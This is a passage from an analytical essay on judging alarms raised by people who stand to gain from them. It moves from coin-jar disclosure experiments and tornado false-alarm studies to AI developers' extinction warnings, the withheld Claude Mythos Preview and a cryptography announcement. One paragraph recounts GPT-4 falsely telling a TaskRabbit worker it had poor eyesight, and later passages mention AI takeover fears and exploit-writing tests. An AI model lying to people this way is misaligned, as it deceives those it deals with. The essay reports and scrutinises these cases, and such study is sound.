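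| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led the guessers to discount the advice more, from about $3 below it to about $6 below it. But the advisers had raised their figures by about $4, so the guesses still rose by roughly $1. With disclosure, the advice was $8 higher than in the group whose advisers had no conflict, and the guesses were $4 higher, so the guessers removed only about half of the exaggeration.

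*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which they inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. For example, an adviser who wants a guess of $20 and expects the listener to take off a fifth will suggest $25.

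Later results are mixed. When one of the 2011 experiments was repeated, advisers recommending sale prices for houses again exaggerated more after disclosure. In some other settings, disclosure has made advice less biased. Ismayilov and Potters concluded in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* that deception and mistrust were about equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisers did not expect listeners to react strongly and did not find lying more acceptable after disclosing. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They found that compulsory disclosure could make the problem worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

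Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is good. Advisers who sincerely believe a conclusion that benefits them are harder to catch, and technical alarms probably come from such people more often than from liars.

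Evidence from medicine suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest does not always reduce trust in the person who has it. American patients who received letters about their doctors' conflicts did not trust them less overall. Among those who still remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth said they trusted their doctor more. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared patients' trust in 2014 and 2016, before and after a public database of drug companies' payments to doctors became available. According to the paper, such disclosure may damage the reputation of doctors in general, including those who took no money, though other changes in health care could have affected trust in the same years.

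Judging by the coin-jar experiments, readers who noticed Richard Danzig's footnote about his seat on a drug company's board would have known to discount his advice on anthrax, but not by how much.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates rated other people's decisions. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The surgeon's reasoning was equally good whether the patient lived or died, but the students rated it as better when the patient survived. The outcome affected their ratings even though those who were asked said it should not.

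The first of these studies had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people. In the original, each student rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes, which might have encouraged comparisons. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one kind of outcome and still found the bias.

Outcomes are sometimes useful evidence about whether a warning was sound. If someone warns of a flood and none comes, the warner may have misread the rainfall data. Baron and Hershey ruled out this use of outcomes by making sure the students knew that they had all the information the decision maker had. People who look back on a real alarm seldom have all the information the warner had, so they can reasonably learn something from the outcome, but they are wrong to treat it as proof that the warning was foolish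 from the start.

Baron and Hershey also found that in gambles for money, students judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. Because of the prevention paradox, people who avert a disaster rarely get this kind of credit.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared U.S. presidential voting from 1988 to 2004 with government spending on natural disasters. When the government doubled relief payments before an election, the president's party gained about half a percentage point of the vote on average. Spending on preparedness did not increase its vote, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage.

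On those figures, spending $1 million on stronger flood defences would prevent $15 million of damage but win no votes, while relief after the flood would win some. That gives politicians little reason to act early on a warning, and makes it harder for them to claim credit if the warning was right. The result shows that voters failed to reward preparedness, but not that they punished it. The study was also not an experiment, because Healy and Malhotra did not assign the money at random.

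Voters may oppose spending on disaster preparedness because they do not know what it achieves. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a newer study in *Political Behavior*, which traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits of preparing, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. If so, a clear account of what a programme prevented could change people's judgement of it.

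### Crying wolf

Many people fear that one false alarm will make the public ignore the next. A warning siren in Carnation, Washington, repeatedly went off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted it and that if it sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

Tornado warnings allow a broader test because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different proportions of false alarms. After allowing for other differences, the study found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

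Simmons and Sutter could not observe why people died. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied decisions directly, using a laboratory game with 354 participants. Players decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Players who received many more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no clear difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers calling the effect significant but only moderate in size.

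Players made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. Someone told there is a 30% chance of ice expects the roads to stay clear on seven nights out of ten, so one clear night is no reason to ignore the next forecast. McAfee's admission that he did not know how many computers had the virus might have protected his credibility in the same way if more reporters had mentioned it.

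A newer study found little sign outside the laboratory that false alarms make people ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in the southeastern United States about tornado warnings and compared their answers with official records for their counties. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real one. Neither the real rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

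This makes it harder to explain the deaths Simmons and Sutter found. If people do not know how often their local warnings are wrong, they can hardly be ignoring them for that reason. They might still react to false alarms they remember, even if they cannot estimate the rate. But Lim and colleagues relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and people who say they would shelter may not do so. Other surveys have produced mixed results, so the cry-wolf effect is probably real in some conditions but weaker than in the fable.

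### From the laboratory to past alarms

These studies suggest that popular verdicts on past alarms may be too harsh or too generous. When a disaster is prevented, people may give too little credit to those who prevented it, because nothing happened. They may also dismiss a true warning because the warner profited, or accept an exaggerated one because the warner's disclosure or apparent sacrifice made it sound honest. None of the studies shows how much to discount a warning for the warner's interest, for example when a company sells the remedy. After a conflict of interest was disclosed, the guessers with the coin jars discounted the advice too little, while people reading about an adviser whose interest matched the client's discounted it too much.

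Most participants were students or people taking online surveys, usually with little money at stake. A company deciding whether to replace its software can hire a second expert, and has more reason to do so than a student guessing the value of a jar of coins. But the journal reviewers were specialists doing their normal work, and even they did not adjust their scores for conflicts of interest.

The research on false alarms has a different limitation. Tornado warnings come repeatedly from a public weather service with nothing to sell, so residents can learn from experience how often they are right. An alarm about recombinant DNA or a collapsing financial system may come only once in a lifetime. It is unclear how much a failed warning about one danger affects belief in a later warning about another, or whether the antivirus industry's later reputation for scaremongering led anyone to leave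 a computer unprotected.

The experiments also cannot show whether a particular person was sincere, though they can help explain why others believed McAfee and Danzig. Cain and colleagues knew what the coins were worth and how they had paid each adviser. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what McAfee thought about the virus or what Danzig thought about resistant anthrax.

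## How far the record applies to warnings from AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have warned for years that AI could one day kill everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and said in a post on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". That post and those around it drew 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), agreed and put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

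Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales campaign. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be an advertisement even if the danger is real. He notes that both companies are considering enormous stock-market listings, and that calling software powerful enough to end civilisation makes it sound capable of ordinary work such as answering customers' emails. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the warnings distract people from harm the companies already do, including environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her summary of their message as "look over here". Others expect the companies to gain from regulation. According to Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*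 (2026), fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

The blogger Alexander (2026) gave the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" plot to make money. Alexander is active in the movement to reduce AI risk, so he is defending his own side.

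### What the companies could gain

The antivirus firms of 1992 sold protection against a virus that somebody else had written. AI developers sell the technology they warn about, so their warnings can work as advertising only if the danger also shows that the technology is useful. Sometimes it does, because a model that can break into computers can also find the security flaws that a bank needs to fix. But much of the talk of extinction concerns models that people cannot control, and a customer gains nothing from software that might not follow instructions.

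If warning of danger helped sell AI, most sellers would presumably do it. Yet in 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not worried about machines matching human abilities, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried either. This weakens the theory that the warnings are advertising, but it doesn't rule out that a particular company is exaggerating. Antivirus sellers also disagreed with one another about the Michelangelo virus, and some of them still exaggerated.

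In 2023 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this account with the testers' transcripts. Researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and stepped in when it lost track of the task. OpenAI left all this out, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. The model did make up the lie about its eyesight, but the audience heard a much more alarming version than the transcripts support. The same happened to newspaper readers when reporters dropped the lower end of John McAfee's range.

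Bender's charge of distraction has a precedent at Asilomar, where the organisers limited the meeting to laboratory accidents and left out ethics and weapons. David Baltimore told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA had probably reduced concern about natural ones, which he considers more effective even now. This could have happened without anyone intending it. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes the related complaint that the industry has set the terms of the AI debate and that journalists rarely ask why its employees should be the authorities on extinction. The dispute over biodefence grants suggests some caution about such claims, though, since the new money seems to have displaced less research than the protesting microbiologists thought. Someone would have to count articles, laws or budgets to find out whether fear of extinction has displaced attention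 to AI's present harms.

The theory about regulation is the most plausible in general, because Edison's company and DuPont both asked for rules that would have hurt their competitors. How well it fits AI developers depends on the remedies they propose. Amodei asked the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", to agree on safety standards, and to limit the speed of progress. A speed limit could help whoever is already ahead, much as Edison's 300-volt limit would have helped direct current, but outside evaluators would inconvenience the leaders too. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. He may be right, but weak rules would not keep out many competitors.

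### How well the replies hold up

Alexander's first argument relies partly on a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey makes it hard to believe that companies invented the worry to raise their share prices. It does not show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because Alexander's figures do not compare the two groups.

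Climate science is an encouraging parallel because researchers with very different funders reached similar conclusions. But they could check their forecasts against measured temperatures, while the AI researchers were estimating the chance of something nobody has seen. The AI researchers do not share an employer, but many of them probably learned the arguments from the same few writers. By Goldman's rule, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

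Former employees provide better evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. These choices are close to statements against interest, like Janet Mertz's decision to destroy her hybrid DNA. They show what Kokotajlo and Coxon believe, but not whether their former employers agree.

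Critics of the warnings also have interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting, for their own reasons, the claim that AI safety is a corporate plot. Their interests are no reason to ignore their arguments, just as Richard Lindzen's ties to think tanks are no reason to ignore his.

Alexander's second argument is that as early as October 2013, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between developers. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do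 we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one senior executive saw caution as an obstacle to making money rather than a way to make it.

Timing also helped to clear the early Year 2000 programmers of suspicion, because they gave their warnings before anyone could sell repairs. Richard Danzig's case shows the limits of this evidence. He feared anthrax before he joined a drug company's board, but his specific warning about resistant strains came afterward. Amodei's general fear predated his stake in Anthropic, so it cannot have come from owning part of the company. But when he claimed in September 2026 that in six to 12 months AI "could be capable" of seizing control of the whole internet, Anthropic had a great deal to gain or lose from how investors saw its technology.

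The views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed in the opposite direction. In February 2015, months before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. A critic could say that voicing this fear helped him recruit staff and donors and later became inconvenient. Or he may simply have become more optimistic after seeing how the models behaved.

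The third argument, that the plot would defeat itself, is weaker than the other two, because companies often adopt bad strategies and a warning can bring in investors for years before it brings in regulators. The argument does have some support. The alarm of September 2026 brought trouble for the companies. Axios describes them as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics, and even Senator Ted Cruz, usually a loud advocate of racing China, said that guardrails were needed. The biologists of 1974 also created a political threat to their own work by speaking up.

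### Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers had held back a model before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent text, but at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei worked there at the time, and according to Alexander he constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Alexander rightly offers this as proof of Amodei's sincerity, but it also suggests that Amodei tends to expect harm early.

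On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the general public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote working exploits 181 times, compared with two in several hundred attempts by an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the model's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for the limited release.

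Outsiders could not check most of the flaws, because more than 99% had not been repaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made their claims hard to verify, and tried to make up for it with hash commitments. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the document produces a completely different string. Anthropic published the strings for some of the hidden reports and promised to publish the reports within 135 days of telling the software's owners. Anyone could then recompute the string and confirm that the report had existed in April. But hashes cannot show whether a flaw is serious or how many others there are.

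Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of serious flaws depends on an extrapolation. Contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If the remaining reports were as accurate, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws. But the company sends contractors the worst-looking flaws first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

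The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version a month later. In June the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

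| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, April | Solved 73% of expert-level tasks; took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts | The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty |
| AI Security Institute, May | Newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network in 3 of 10 | Still a simulation |
| Epoch AI's index of tests, mostly of writing exploits | About 7 months ahead of the previous trend | The plausible range was 3 to 13 months, and some scores came from the developers |
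| Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations | 262% above the 2025 level in May | Organisations were also spending far more on looking |
| Maintainers of curl, a widely used program | One minor flaw and four false alarms | Other AI tools had already searched the code |

Epoch AI concluded that the model was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear because earlier models were already good at that. Part of the danger was therefore real, and outsiders most thoroughly tested the part that Anthropic said had worried it most.

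Outsiders had more evidence beforehand about Mythos Preview than about the Michelangelo virus, but they will have less afterwards. In 1992 anyone with an infected disk could take the virus apart and see what it did, but nobody except IBM had measured how common it was. On 6 March people could count the ruined computers. Outsiders cannot take Mythos Preview apart, because Anthropic decides who may use it, but they can test it and count the flaws that its users report. Nobody will ever be able to count the attacks that would have followed a general release.

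The closest thing to a control group is GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on several tests and was released to the public without a catastrophe. However, Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to separate the two models. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic withheld was clearly better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is only weak evidence that Anthropic's decision was unnecessary.

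Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, which is some evidence that it believed the warning. But it also gained publicity, as newspapers around the world reported that it had built something too powerful to sell. Instead of releasing the model publicly, it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to defend their own software. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Like Symantec's free Michelangelo remover, the offer was useful and also introduced potential customers to the product.

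Anthropic had almost complete control over the remedy, since it judged the danger, chose who would get early protection and decided when the danger had passed. A small software firm outside the programme had no say in these decisions. By September Anthropic was selling the public Claude Fable 5.1, which mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes as the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. The company had said in April that it wanted to develop such safeguards before a wide release, so the sale isn't evidence of bad faith.

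Whether the restriction was proportionate depends on how much damage attackers would have done in those months, and nobody has a good estimate. The software developer Simon Willison, who did not have access, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

### The cryptography announcement

The statement of 5 December 2026 by Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders even less to test. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, but published no hashes or examples. Bitcoin owners, for instance, could not tell whether the findings affected the mathematics behind the currency's signatures.

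Governments supplied most of the confirmation. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in December 2026. The US had briefed the agency, so its agreement is stronger evidence if its own mathematicians checked the work. On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be true if the weaknesses are serious but difficult to exploit.

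The companies' tone does not fit the theory that they exaggerate danger for publicity. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, which Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took as a strong sign that no catastrophe was coming. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will take money and effort. The replacement standards belong to the US government, not to either company. However, the companies also told everyone that their unreleased models could do mathematics that generations of cryptographers had missed. Reassuring the public may have been responsible in any case, and Ben Bernanke had similar reasons to sound calm in public in 2008.

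### Comparing AI with Asilomar

Katja Grace's 2015 study of Asilomar is the most careful attempt to apply one of these precedents to AI. Critics had suggested that preparing for dangerous AI was too ambitious to succeed, so she listed the features that made the effort look hopeless and checked whether Asilomar had shared them. She did not set out to judge whether the scientists who raised the alarm were sincere.

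| Feature | Recombinant DNA | AI, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, but much like known germs | Greater, with possibilities such as rule by non-humans |
| Support from leading scientists | Strong, though some disagreed | Weaker, and AI researchers rarely led the effort |
| Difficulty of the prediction | Speculative and spread over several fields | Similar |
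| Value of the precautions if the danger was false | Low, except for better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Poor | Also poor |
| Time until the danger | Almost none | Mostly 15 years or more |

The biggest difference was how soon the danger was expected, and that difference has since shrunk. Amodei now speaks of months, and Coxon of the end of the decade. Leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also joined in the warnings. The AI warnings therefore resemble those of 1975 more than they did when Grace compared them. This doesn't make them more likely to be true, because the fears of 1975 were immediate and well supported but turned out to be almost baseless.

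Grace also reports that top scientists became much more worried about recombinant DNA once less skilled colleagues could use it, which bears directly on AI companies. The scientists may have been right that beginners were more dangerous, or they may have trusted themselves too much. Martin Rees suspected that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because fields are larger and commercial pressure is stronger.

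Anthropic has used a more reassuring precedent. Carlini and colleagues compare the company's AI model Mythos Preview with fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually too, after a period that "may be tumultuous". This is only one precedent, and Anthropic, which sells the model, chose it.

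### Where AI developers differ from earlier warners

Most people who raised the earlier alarms did not make the thing they feared. Treasury officials did not issue the bad mortgages, and climate scientists do not run coal mines. AI developers do make it, which should discourage them from raising alarms for their own benefit, since a frightened public may restrict or refuse the product. This deterrent is weakest for warnings about what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, because they also describe how capable the model is. It is stronger for warnings that a company cannot control its models. Claims about what a model can do are therefore the first place to look for exaggeration.

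The molecular biologists also warned about their own work, but they stopped the experiments they feared, at least for a while, whereas AI companies keep building. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the natural reaction of anyone who learns that the developers believe their own warnings and are "STILL GOING FULL SPEED AHEAD". He finds this hard to defend.

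AI developers who warn of danger and keep building may be sincere. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a worldwide pause, but argues that if nobody can arrange one, careless companies will overtake a careful company that stops, so it would do better to stay ahead and use its lead for safety research at the last moment. Buterin answers that this amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. Berg's observation that scientists found everyone's experiments risky except their own gives Buterin's worry some support.

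Continuing to build is weak evidence of whether a company's warnings are sincere. Suppose a company is as likely to be sincere as not, that a sincere one would keep building 80% of the time because it fears its rivals, and that an insincere one always would. Seeing it continue lowers the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). Continuing would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if sincere companies would nearly always stop, and whether they would is the underlying disagreement between Buterin and Alexander. The developers have still lost the evidence of sincerity that a real pause would have given them.

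AI developers also hold more of the evidence than most earlier warners did. Axios points out that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early results from later ones months ahead. Biologists anywhere could repeat a recombinant DNA experiment, and the Treasury at least shared its knowledge of the banks with the Federal Reserve. When only the warner can see the data, exaggeration is easier and honest mistakes last longer. A company can also hide a danger as easily as exaggerate one. The British tests of Mythos Preview reduced this problem, but they depended on Anthropic's willingness to provide the model.

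Finally, most AI warnings set no date by which they can be proved wrong. Amodei's six to 12 months is an exception, although "could be capable" is hard to disprove. Hubinger's estimate is more typical. Someone who thinks the true chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% would, if humanity survived the decade, lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.9495). Hubinger would therefore have little to fear from being wrong, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be alive to confirm his warning. This makes careless or strategic alarm less risky than it was for McAfee, who had to answer reporters' questions on 6 March. But it also means that most AI warnings lack the kind of deadline that prompted McAfee's customers to buy.
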